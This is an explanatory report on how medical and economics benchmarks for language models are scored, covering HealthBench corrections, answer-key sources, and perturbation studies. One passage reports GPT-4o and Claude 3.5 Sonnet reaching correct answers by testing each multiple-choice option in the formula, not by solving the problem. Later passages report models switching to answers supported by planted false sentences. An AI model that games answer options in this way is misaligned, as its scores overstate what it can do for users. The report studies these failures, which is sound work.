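OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September 2026 after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly. The table shows the corrected figures, with the adjusted scores of GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians validated.

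| Benchmark | Astra, unadjusted | Mean length (characters) | Astra, adjusted | GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| HealthBench | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 | 33.1 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.4 | 1,742 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

At launch, before the correction, the software company Vellum recorded an adjusted score of 63.4 for Astra on HealthBench Professional. The wrong configuration had lowered the score by 1.3 points, which equals Astra's entire lead over Sol on HealthBench. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 525 tasks and an assumed standard deviation of 40 points in item scores, the 95% interval for one model is about ±3.4 points. As on MedQA, comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, so Astra's 4.2-point lead on HealthBench Professional may well be real.

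OpenAI believes the best models are close to HealthBench's noise ceiling, the score beyond which further gains reflect luck with the grader and the rubric authors' individual preferences more than better replies. A ceiling near 60 out of 100 is plausible because a reply gets full marks only if it does everything that a particular physician thought worth listing, and another physician might have made a different list.

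The scores fit this view. The five models in the system card score from 55.8 to 58.3 on HealthBench, but from 51.8 to 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. When HealthBench came out in 2025, o3 scored 60, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9, so the score has not risen in more than a year, though this may be because newer models write shorter replies. On HealthBench Consensus, all five models score between 95.1 and 95.6. They meet nearly all the criteria that physicians agree on and lose most of their points elsewhere.

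As with MedQA, the models may instead share a real weakness, such as failing to ask for missing information. A second group of physicians could test this by writing new rubrics for the same conversations. If the points that models lose under the first set of rubrics were mostly noise, they would lose points in different places under the second. OpenAI argues for the newer benchmark by saying that gains on it have been much better at predicting gains in other internal tests, but outsiders can't check this.

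Outsiders can at least rerun the benchmarks, because OpenAI has published the data. In the KMed-31B report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.08 on HealthBench Professional, close to OpenAI's 60.5, but 41.21 on HealthBench Hard, where OpenAI reports only 33.1. An eight-point gap for the same model suggests that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. The outside score is the higher one, so the gap is not a sign that OpenAI inflates its results. AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a page that collects published scores, ranked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on 21 October 2026 with 69.2. The page doesn't show whether that score is adjusted for length. It beats Astra's score either way, but by only one point if it is unadjusted.

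The more serious conflict of interest is in the benchmark's design. OpenAI decided which qualities to reward, and it also uses its physician network to define good replies for its own models. If the same ideas about a good reply shape both the training and the rubrics, OpenAI's models have an advantage even when the scoring is honest.

### What it means to beat physicians

Physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, below GPT-5.4 on its own (48.1) and about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that the physicians answered tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. These conditions favoured them, and the selection of tasks probably did too, since many of the conversations were chosen because models had found them difficult.

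But a score of 43.7 doesn't mean that physicians were wrong more than half the time. Doctors rarely write chat replies to medical questions, as OpenAI acknowledged when it made a similar comparison for the first HealthBench. A specialist answering a colleague may write two sentences with the right drug and dose, and leave out the monitoring that any colleague would arrange. Mentioning that monitoring might earn several points on a rubric. Physicians haven't had their answers graded this way, but a developer can train a model on thousands of rubrics until it habitually covers what they tend to list. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects in which this kind of training raised HealthBench scores, and another in which it made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

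The earlier comparison also shows how quickly the physician baseline became outdated. Physicians could improve replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians.

Unfamiliarity with the format is probably not the whole explanation. In OpenAI's later comparison, the replies were judged by a panel of physicians rather than a grader model. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than the physicians who wrote replies, and more often asked for information it needed. These are differences in substance, not format. The result supports the claim that current models write better replies to health messages than most doctors would.

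### General models and clinical tools

If rubrics reward a style that general chatbots have learnt, tools built for clinicians should score lower than their medical knowledge would suggest. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, provide an independent test by comparing three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians that look up medical sources before they answer. The researchers drew 500 questions at random from MedQA and 500 single-message conversations from HealthBench, and had to type each one into the clinical products by hand. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and for HealthBench it used the criteria that physicians had agreed on.

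| System | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The clinical tools were only slightly behind on the exam questions, and neither differed significantly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, where the tools did worse on completeness, communication, awareness of context and conversations about emergency referrals. The shortfall on emergency referrals is harder to dismiss as a difference in style. The 89.6% is a useful correction to the perfect score OpenEvidence had advertised on the US licensing exam, although the company may have used a different set of questions.

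The HealthBench result is harder to interpret. Many of its conversations involve laypeople, while the two products serve clinicians, who don't need plain-language advice about when to call an ambulance. The highest-scoring model also comes from the company that wrote the rubrics and built the grader. One of the researchers consults for Google, but Google's model came second, so this is unlikely to explain the main result.

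A later study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), was more favorable to OpenEvidence. Experts judged answers to questions that had come up in clinical work, and they rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness and source quality. One of the analyses included only people who already used OpenEvidence, and they may have preferred a familiar kind of answer, but the tool also led in an analysis that accounted for answer length. The product may have improved between the two studies. Both results may also be right, if OpenEvidence answers a doctor's specific question well but does poorly on a rubric written for a much wider range of users.

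## What counts as a correct answer in economics?

Economists agree on less than doctors do, so anyone who writes an economics benchmark must first decide where the correct answers come from. Three common sources are a calculation from a stated economic model, the result of a published study, and a vote by a panel of economists.

Economic theory, empirical studies and polls of economists can give different answers to the same question. If a question asks what happens to employment when the minimum wage rises, the standard supply-and-demand model predicts that it falls. But when David Card and Alan Krueger studied fast-food restaurants in New Jersey after the state raised its minimum wage in 1992, they found no sign that employment had fallen. Economists polled on whether a particular increase would reduce employment are often divided. A language model that answers "employment falls" would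 be right according to the theory, wrong according to the New Jersey study and perhaps right according to a poll.

### Answers derived from a model

MMLU includes high-school microeconomics, high-school macroeconomics and econometrics (the statistical side of the field). A microeconomics question might ask what happens to the price of coffee if frost destroys much of the crop. The correct answer is that it rises, because supply has fallen and demand has not changed. Few economists would dispute that answer. However, MMLU's questions have been public since 2020, so models may have been trained on them.

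Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *STEER-ME* by generating new questions. They divided the microeconomics of consumers, firms and markets into 58 skills and, for more than half of them, wrote templates by hand with blanks for the numbers. GPT-4o then rewrote the templates for up to ten settings, such as medicine, sport and gambling, and a program filled the blanks with sensible random numbers and calculated the correct answer. The researchers checked a sample of the finished templates and judged 99.88% of them valid, so the answer key should contain very few errors.

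One of their questions is about John, whose company makes leather wallets. He has 3.3 units of capital and wants to know how many more to invest for tomorrow. The question gives his production function, the probabilities of three possible prices, a discount factor for future revenue and the cost of adding capital. Combining these, his expected profit from adding x units is

profit = 4.03 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x²

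Profit is highest where an extra unit of capital adds as much to revenue as to cost, so 1.81 / (3.3 + x)^0.55 = 2x. The solution is x ≈ 0.44, which is the answer in the answer key.

On one multiple-choice question about profit, GPT-4o put each of the four options (0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09) into the profit formula and picked the one with the best result. Raman and colleagues spot-checked correct answers to such questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them used this shortcut. When they showed GPT-4o the options only after it had worked through the problem, its accuracy on profit questions fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With no options at all, as when a real business owner asks how much to invest, no model they tried got more than 10% right.

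The models also tended to solve a slightly different problem from the one in the question. Some questions asked how much a person should spend now and how much to save when income changes over time, which is close to what many households want to know. In 36.2% of its wrong answers to these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated two years of future income as if it all arrived after one year. Suppose someone will receive $1,000 in each of the next two years and discounts future income by 5% a year. The income is worth $950 + $902.50 = $1,852.50 today, but the shortcut gives 0.95 × $2,000 = $1,900. Both figures look plausible, and most users would have no way to tell that the second is wrong.

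The setting of a question also affected the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on questions about two theorems on the efficiency of competitive markets differed by as much as 66 percentage points between questions that used familiar consumer goods and questions that used technology. Raman and colleagues suggest that goods common in textbooks, such as apples and mugs, helped the model identify the questions as textbook problems.

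In the study, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, came first on all 13 skills it was tested on. Current models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the answer key still has the same limits. A perfect score would show that a model can get from stated assumptions to the right conclusion, but real business owners have to estimate the production function and price probabilities that John already knows.

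### Answers taken from published studies

The effect of an economic change can depend on where it happens. Lower interest rates may lead people with large mortgages to spend more, and retirees who live on interest from savings to spend less. An answer key based on evidence therefore has to include the setting it applies to.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) contains findings from studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting and one of four labels. "Plus" and "minus" mean the study reported a statistically significant increase or decrease, "none" means it found no significant effect, and "mixed" means its results pointed in different directions. Language models extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies, and three other models filtered out the weakest 27.3%. Three economics professors checked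 206 of the unfiltered findings and rated the label at least mostly correct in 97.6% of cases, so the answer key seems to reflect the studies accurately.

The studies themselves may be wrong. The label "none" is especially hard to interpret, because a small study can miss an effect that a larger one would detect. The key would then have "none" for the small study and "plus" for the larger one, even if the true effect was the same in both.

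In the first of three tasks, a model reads the description of the setting and predicts the label. The best scores were 83.9% on economics, by Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.1% on finance, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But across all three tasks, the 19 models tested identified only 19% of the "none" cases on average. They seem to predict an effect for anything economists have studied. This matters for advice because sometimes the correct answer to a question about money is that the choice will make little difference.

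Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from the questions and gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the option of answering "unknown". It answered "unknown" to fewer than 10% of them, whereas a model that accounted for how much the answer depends on the setting would have done so more often.

The second task adds a finding from a related study. For example, a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province found that a higher subsidy made people more likely to take up insurance. The model must predict whether the same holds on a subsidised insurance exchange in the United States. The two studies have the same label in 291 of the 415 pairs, so a program that always copied the first label would be right 70.1% of the time. The 19 models averaged 74.8%, only 4.7 percentage points higher.

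The other 124 pairs are more informative. Lee and colleagues asked the models about the same settings with no other finding, with an unrelated finding, and with the related finding. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Information besides the new setting | Studies have the same label | Studies have different labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated finding | 79.4% | 51.8% |
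| The related finding | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related finding helped when it applied to the new setting and hurt when it didn't. Extra text alone can't explain this, because the unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four points in both columns. Chatbots that search the web before answering may well have the same problem. A sound study from another country could make their advice worse if they don't check whether it applies.

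The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was much less affected. It scored 80.6% on the pairs with different labels and 87.7% on the third task, where the average was 58.7%. In that task, Lee and colleagues replaced the label of the first study with a false one without telling the models. Like a test of deference, this measures whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure, but the false claim is presented as evidence rather than as the user's opinion.

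Gemini 3.1 Pro may have answered some items from memory. Given only the cause, outcome and setting, it could name the title, an author and the journal of the original study for 78% of a sample of 68 items. However, models were not consistently more accurate on the studies they could name. On 101 new pairs in which the second study appeared after August 2025, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 (84.2%) and Qwen3 32B (86.1%), an open model from Alibaba, both overtook it. The average for all 19 models fell by only 2.6 points. Memory may explain part of Gemini's lead, but it doesn't explain most of the models' accuracy.

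### When economists score below the models

Lee and colleagues also gave ten questions per task to each of three economists, who saw the same information as the models. The table compares the economists' accuracy with the models' averages on those questions.

| Task | Economists | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% | 47.9% |
| 1, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
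| 2, all pairs | 70.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| 2, different labels | 47.2% | 36.3% | 22.6% |
| 3, false label | 23.3% | 50.3% | 39.0% |

These three professors had also checked the findings more than eight months earlier, and two of them co-wrote the paper. With only 30 answers per task, the 70.0% on Task 2 could easily have been 55% or 80%, so it doesn't show a difference between the economists and the closed models. The economists' lead on pairs with different labels rests on even fewer answers. Their low score on Task 3 is less likely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 7 correct answers out of 30 runs from about 12% to 41%.

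On Task 3, the economists may have trusted what they read. Anyone who believed the false label and applied it to the new setting would score about 10% on the full task, because that label matches the second study's in only 124 of 1,245 questions. An economist who relies on a finding from a good journal is being sensible. We want an adviser to notice false claims, but the questions offered few ways to do so except already knowing the research.

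The result on the economics part of Task 1 is better evidence about the answer key, since nobody falsified anything there. The exam teachers' 97% on the Spanish medical exam is strong evidence that its questions can be answered from the information they contain. Economists choosing among four labels got about a third right, so the description probably doesn't contain enough to settle the answer. A model that does better must be drawing on something else, such as wide reading of similar studies. The ability to predict what a study reported is useful, but the score doesn't show that the models are better economists. The three professors also had to answer questions outside their own specialties, where a model's breadth helps most.

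When experts score lower than the models, the models may know more, or the answer key may depend on details that no expert could infer. Testing more economists in their own fields, with questions based on studies too recent for the models to have seen, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Answers taken from a vote

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks prominent academic economists whether they agree with statements about policy or markets. Its panels, formerly known as the IGM Economic Experts Panel, cover the United States, Europe and finance. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, used 885 of these statements and counted the economists' most common vote on each as the correct answer. 179 economists had given 45,983 responses to these statements since 2011.

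The researchers gave 15 models from five developers the same prompt, asking each to act as an expert academic economist, choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give a short reason, and state its confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economists' most common vote most often, on 64.63% of statements, followed by GPT-5.2 with 63.62%. Grok 4.1 came last with 45.20%. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched the most common vote on 58.87% of statements but was within one step of it on 96.61%.

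Individual economists chose the panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, again scoring lower than most of the models (13 of 15). This is largely because the economists disagree with each other, which lowers their average score. Suppose four of ten economists agree with a statement, three are uncertain and three disagree. The answer key is then "agree", so the economists' accuracy is 40%, while a model that has learnt which view is most common gets full marks. The six economists marked wrong may have good reasons for their answers, and later evidence may prove them right.

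Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this key conflates agreement with the dominant view and correctness. This probably also affects one of their main findings, that models match the panel less often when economists disagree. About 74% of an apparent drop in accuracy on recent statements disappeared once the analysis accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. In some of the most disputed areas of finance and macroeconomics, accuracy fell below 40% while the models remained confident. Models may reason less well about disputed questions. But when the vote is close, a few economists changing their minds would change the key, so we would expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with it more often.

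The models also expressed themselves differently from the economists:

| Response | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | not offered |

Leaving out the abstentions raises the economists' share of "strongly agree" to 16%, which slightly widens the contrast. Some of the models' misses must come from how rarely they give that answer, because a model that never strongly agrees can't match a panel that does. Yet the same models reported more confidence than the economists, an average of 7.47 out of 10 compared with 5.78. Their confidence was also a poor guide to when they were right, since it was never more than 0.57 points higher on average for answers that matched the panel than for those that did not. A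 user could therefore think the same model more or less cautious than an economist, depending on whether they saw only its "agree" or only its confidence score.

Pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists. On the most disputed third of statements, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Someone who gets the same answer to a financial question from three chatbots has therefore learnt less than if three economists had agreed.

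The models' votes leaned slightly towards market-oriented views. Economists sometimes contrast "freshwater" institutions such as Chicago, which have a reputation for trusting markets, with "saltwater" ones such as Harvard and MIT, which are more open to government intervention. On the same statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist than one from neither group, and 1.9 points more likely to match a saltwater economist. Ten of the 15 models leaned the same way, while GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference. But on 346 disputed statements, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to those of a simulated saltwater economist than to those of a simulated freshwater one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the simulated views, so the comparison with economists' real votes is better evidence. Overall, the lean is small and depends on how researchers measure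 it.

All these figures come from one wording of the question, so they don't measure how much the answers depend on wording. Most of the models also answered with extended reasoning turned off, and turning it on might change the results.

### Decisions instead of answers

People often have to start making economic decisions before they know the facts that a textbook question would supply. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a model run a small simulated business task for 100 rounds. In each round, the model makes a decision, sees the result and can keep notes for the next round.

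In one task, the model buys equipment within a budget without knowing how effective each product is. The number of workers the equipment can support depends on having a balance of different kinds. With two kinds, say desks and computers, it is the square root of the product of the two quantities. Desks for 16 people and computers for 4 support √(16 × 4) = 8 workers, whereas enough of each for 10 people supports 10. If the budget allows at most 10 workers and the model's best plan supports 8, its score is 80 out of 100. In the other tasks, the model matches workers with jobs when their preferences are unknown, and sets prices while demand shifts in a pattern it has to discover. The pricing score is the profit over the last 50 rounds as a share of the highest possible profit.

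As in STEER-ME, the researchers can calculate the correct answer exactly from a formula, but here the model has to learn how the market works by trying things out. Across eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, scores at the hardest level rose with release date by about 41 points a year on buying, 50 on matching and 18 on pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 99.6 on buying, so that task is already close to saturation, although the researchers can make it harder by adding products.

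Some choices have no correct answer even in a simulation. A manager who gives most of the work to the fastest employees gets more done but pays the others less. For cases like this, Fish and colleagues use what they call litmus tests, which measure how a model trades one goal against another. They also report how consistent its choices are and how well it does when it has only one goal. If a model can't maximise output when that is its only goal, then low output when it must also consider equality isn't evidence that it prefers equality.

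One of these tests measures patience by offering the model choices between money now and more money later. The results hardly changed across 36 wordings of the prompt. Patience matters in personal finance because how much to save depends partly on how someone feels about waiting. A model with a stable preference might pass it on to a user who didn't ask for it, and a benchmark with a single answer key would not reveal this.

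### Finance exams and personal advice

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, which has three levels and is for investment professionals, is the closest thing in finance to a medical licensing exam. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and three other recent models passed all three levels on 980 mock questions. GPT-4 had failed the third level.

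The CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass mark, so what counts as "passed" depends on the threshold each paper uses. For the second and third levels, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) uses an estimate of 60% overall with at least 50% in every topic. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) requires 65% at the third level, so a model that scored 62% there could pass in the first paper and fail in the second. The second paper also includes essay questions, which are closer to an adviser's work than multiple choice is. The models' essay scores varied considerably, even though the best models scored nearly the same on multiple choice.

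Newer benchmarks grade longer professional tasks with rubrics. In *ProfBench* (2025), professionals wrote the criteria for tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 65.9% overall. *ICBCBench* (2026) covers financial research reports. Experts drafted its rubrics, GPT-5.4 refined them, and at least three more experts reviewed each rubric before Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used them for grading. The answer key in such benchmarks is a set of professional opinions about what good work contains, so they share HealthBench's problems.

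*FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a grader model agreed much more closely with human experts when it had a rubric. The correlation between their scores rose from 0.204 without the rubric to 0.627 with it, which still leaves about 60% of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained (1 − 0.627² = 0.61). The human graders agreed closely with each other when they used the rubric. Their disagreements were rarely about whether the numbers were right and more often about whether someone else could check and maintain the work.

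These results matter to a bank that wants help with research reports, but they are little evidence of whether a chatbot can advise a family, because the professional tasks barely cover household debt, pensions or income tax. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer, with questions on personal finance. On income tax planning, six closed models scored between 40% and 100%, and six open models between 10% and 30%. On retirement planning, the ranges were 65% to 100% and 30% to 55%. All these scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per topic, so differences of 10 or 15 points between two models may be due to chance. The gap between the two groups on tax is too wide to be explained that way. The correct answers to tax questions also apply in only one country and may change with the next budget.

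*AI Financial Advice* (2026), the benchmark most directly about advice, uses the first kind of answer key. It compares ChatGPT's recommendations with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spend and save over their lives. According to this theory, people should keep their spending fairly steady when their income changes, spread their investments, and rebalance them as prices move. ChatGPT receives a description of someone's finances, then one request for advice on spending and saving and another for advice on investing. The researchers also surveyed people about how they would ask for such advice, because the quality of a recommendation depends on what the user asks and discloses as well as on the model. Someone with $8,000 of credit card debt who asks only which fund to buy may get a sensible answer about funds, even though paying off the debt would leave them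 better off.

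## Do correct answers survive irrelevant or misleading additions to the question?

People asking for advice often include irrelevant details, and sometimes they paste in a document that contains a mistake. Researchers test how much this matters by adding similar material to benchmark questions and counting how many answers change.

### How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test asks a model the same question twice, once as written and once with a change, to isolate the effect of that change. Comparing different sets of questions can't do this. If a model gets 90% of clearly written exam questions right but only 70% of questions based on disorganized hospital notes, the disorganization may have caused the gap, but the notes may also describe rarer diseases. For example, the second version of the item about the pregnant woman with Graves' disease could add that she teaches at a primary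 school and has recently moved house. Propylthiouracil is still the correct answer. The disease, the options and anything the model memorized about the item during training are also unchanged, so only the added sentence can explain a consistent difference in accuracy.

A fall in accuracy can understate how many answers change. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right before text is added and 70 after may have lost ten correct answers, or lost 25 and gained 15. Some researchers therefore report the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. That share can overstate the effect of the added text, because models sometimes answer the same question differently and would get a few of these questions wrong on a second try anyway. Asking each version several times shows how often this happens.

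### An irrelevant passage in economics problems

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, applied this method to 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, which together form the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark (GERB). Each problem has one verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, but a much shorter invented one shows the idea:

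> A firm has no competitors and faces the demand curve P = 100 − 2Q. Each unit costs $20 to make. What price maximises its profit?

Suppose a firm can sell Q units at a price of 100 − 2Q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Revenue is (100 − 2Q) × Q, so one more unit adds 100 − 4Q to it. Setting this equal to $20 gives Q = 20 and a price of $60. Adding the sentence "Last year the firm spent $400 on a new logo" to the question doesn't change the best price, because the $400 is gone whatever the firm charges. A model that raises the price to recover the $400 will get the question wrong.

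The real problems have a median length of 226 words, and the irrelevant passage adds a median of 37. Akimitsu used a two-by-two design, presenting each problem with and without the passage, and with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation." Thirty-eight models answered all four versions of the 60 problems five times, giving 45,600 responses. All but 198 contained a complete answer that a grader could score.

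| Prompt | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.2% | 43.6% | −11.6 points |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | −13.1 points |

The passage lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 18. The models averaged 58.7% without it, so they lost roughly one correct answer in five. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, by up to 27.3 points, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed. The best model scored 83.4% without the passage, so GERB is far from saturation.

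Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points. The passage lowered accuracy by about as much with an explanation as without one, even though writing out the steps gives a model a chance to notice that it never needs the logo. The share of explanations with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning barely changed (85.9% and 84.6%). A business owner who only checks whether an answer is well argued would therefore miss most of these errors.

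Models that reason by default, working through a problem before they write the visible answer, lost 11.4 points. Models that can reason but don't by default lost 12.8, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, since differences this small could be due to chance. But the groups started with different scores. The models that reason by default lost 17% of their correct answers (11.4 of 66.5 points), and those with no reasoning mode lost 31% (13.9 of 44.3). This is weak evidence because the last group has only five models, but reasoning may still help.

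The models also rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The paper's title therefore claims too much. Rating a question as slightly easier also doesn't show that a model is more confident in a particular wrong answer.

The passage seemed to reduce accuracy most on problems the models rated easy. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the quarter of cases they rated easiest and by 6.1 points in the quarter they rated hardest. But in 42% of the hardest cases, compared with 14% of the easiest, the model had failed all ten attempts without the passage, so its accuracy could not fall any further. The pattern weakened when Akimitsu excluded these cases.

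Errors by the grader model, xAI's Grok 4.3, are unlikely to explain the main result. A second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample of 2,634 responses. The loss was also larger on answers that a fixed rule could mark (21 points) than on those the grader had to mark (10 points).

Other limits are more serious. Akimitsu wrote the paper alone, and because the problems are private, readers can't easily check that every added passage is irrelevant. Researchers can request access if they agree not to republish the problems. Akimitsu also ran every model on its default settings, which left reasoning off in 16 models that support it, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. These models may give better answers with reasoning on than the figures suggest.

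The comparison is also between questions with a passage and questions without one, so it doesn't separate the effect of a tempting detail from the effect of a longer question. When Lee and colleagues added an unrelated finding to their questions about published studies, accuracy fell by only about four points. The difference may be due to Akimitsu's passages, which look relevant, or to the longer calculations, in which an early mistake makes the later steps wrong.

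### Changing the answer options

Researchers can also change the answer options without changing the case. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of complex cases from American Medical Association journals, where each case ends with "What would you do next?" They started with the correct answer and one wrong option, then added more wrong options one at a time. Accuracy fell at each step, and they conclude that models have more trouble identifying the correct answer as the number of options grows.

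However, guessing alone would produce such a fall. Suppose a model can answer 55% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 55 + 45/2 = 77.5% with two options, 70% with three, and about 66% with four. Adding the third option lowers its score by 7.5 points and adding the fourth lowers it by about 4, without any distraction. The reported losses for Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest open model in the study, were 7 and 4 points on MedQA. On the journal cases it lost 10 and then 7 points, while guessing would produce losses of 10 and 5, so distraction may play a small part there.

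The other main change removes the correct answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues did this to MedQA questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Guo and colleagues report that the largest fall in performance was 38%.

Guo and colleagues applied the same idea by replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", which left three wrong options. On the journal cases, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about half the time. Random guessing would give 25%. Otherwise, the models recommended something the answer key counts as wrong.

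Replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" can cause a defensible choice to be marked wrong. In the thyroid item, which is about the most appropriate treatment, a doctor who no longer had propylthiouracil as an option might choose methimazole, reasoning that a second-best drug is better than leaving the disease untreated. Under the new answer key, that would be a mistake. Guo and colleagues instructed the models to rule out every option before choosing "None of the above", but they didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right one, so we can't tell how many of the errors were defensible.

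Their comparison of different wordings avoids this problem. They kept the case and the three wrong options but changed the wording of the fourth. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Since the medicine was identical, the wording must explain the drop. Part of the drop may be reasonable, since a model that has ruled out every other option does know something. But in another test, where both "None of the above" and "I don't know" were available, the models picked a wrong answer in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the question set, and "I don't know", which would have warned a patient, in only 5% to 9%. Many of those wrong answers must have been guesses or mistaken beliefs.

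These results come from runs in which the models had to reply with only the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first raised the rate at which the models chose "None of the above" by 2 to 9 points on average, but lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ordinary questions by 10 to 13 points. Akimitsu found the opposite effect for explanations. It isn't clear why the findings differ, although the two studies used different models, subjects and prompts.

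### Adding a false statement

An irrelevant detail is easier to ignore than a false statement about what the question asks. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested false statements on 10,932 items, most of them from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and a Chinese set about patient care. A language model wrote a sentence supporting each wrong option. For the thyroid item, such a sentence might read, "Current guidelines advise against propylthiouracil in patients who have lost more than 4 kg." No such guideline exists, so the correct answer stays the same.

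The researchers tested 11 configurations of seven models, running four of the models at two reasoning settings each. Adding one false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. About a third of the false sentences present the claim as the patient's own belief, so they test whether a model defers to the patient. The table's accuracy columns include those sentences, but its last two columns exclude them.

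| Model | Accuracy, original items | Accuracy with a false sentence | Correct answers lost, no source given | Correct answers lost, authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 75.6% | 47.5% | 58.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5% | 29.9% | 84.6% | 94.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
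| Average of 11 configurations | 71.1% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the original items, but when the false sentence cited a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol, it failed 94% of the items it had previously answered correctly. MedGemma, which Google built for medicine, also lost most of its correct answers, so medical training does not guarantee resistance to false information.

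The models often switched to the answer that the added sentence supported. Across all the sentences, 51.5% of correct answers became wrong, and 45.4% changed to the supported option, which is almost nine in ten of the lost answers. If the extra text had only confused the models into choosing at random among the three wrong options, they would have picked that one about a third of the time.

The content of the false sentence made a large difference. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to give a drug, overturned 64.1% of correct answers, and altered thresholds for test results overturned 60.9%. Sentences that drew attention to an irrelevant detail, which are the closest to Akimitsu's passages, overturned only 20.9%. These results suggest that models ignore irrelevant facts fairly well but have much more trouble with false rules.

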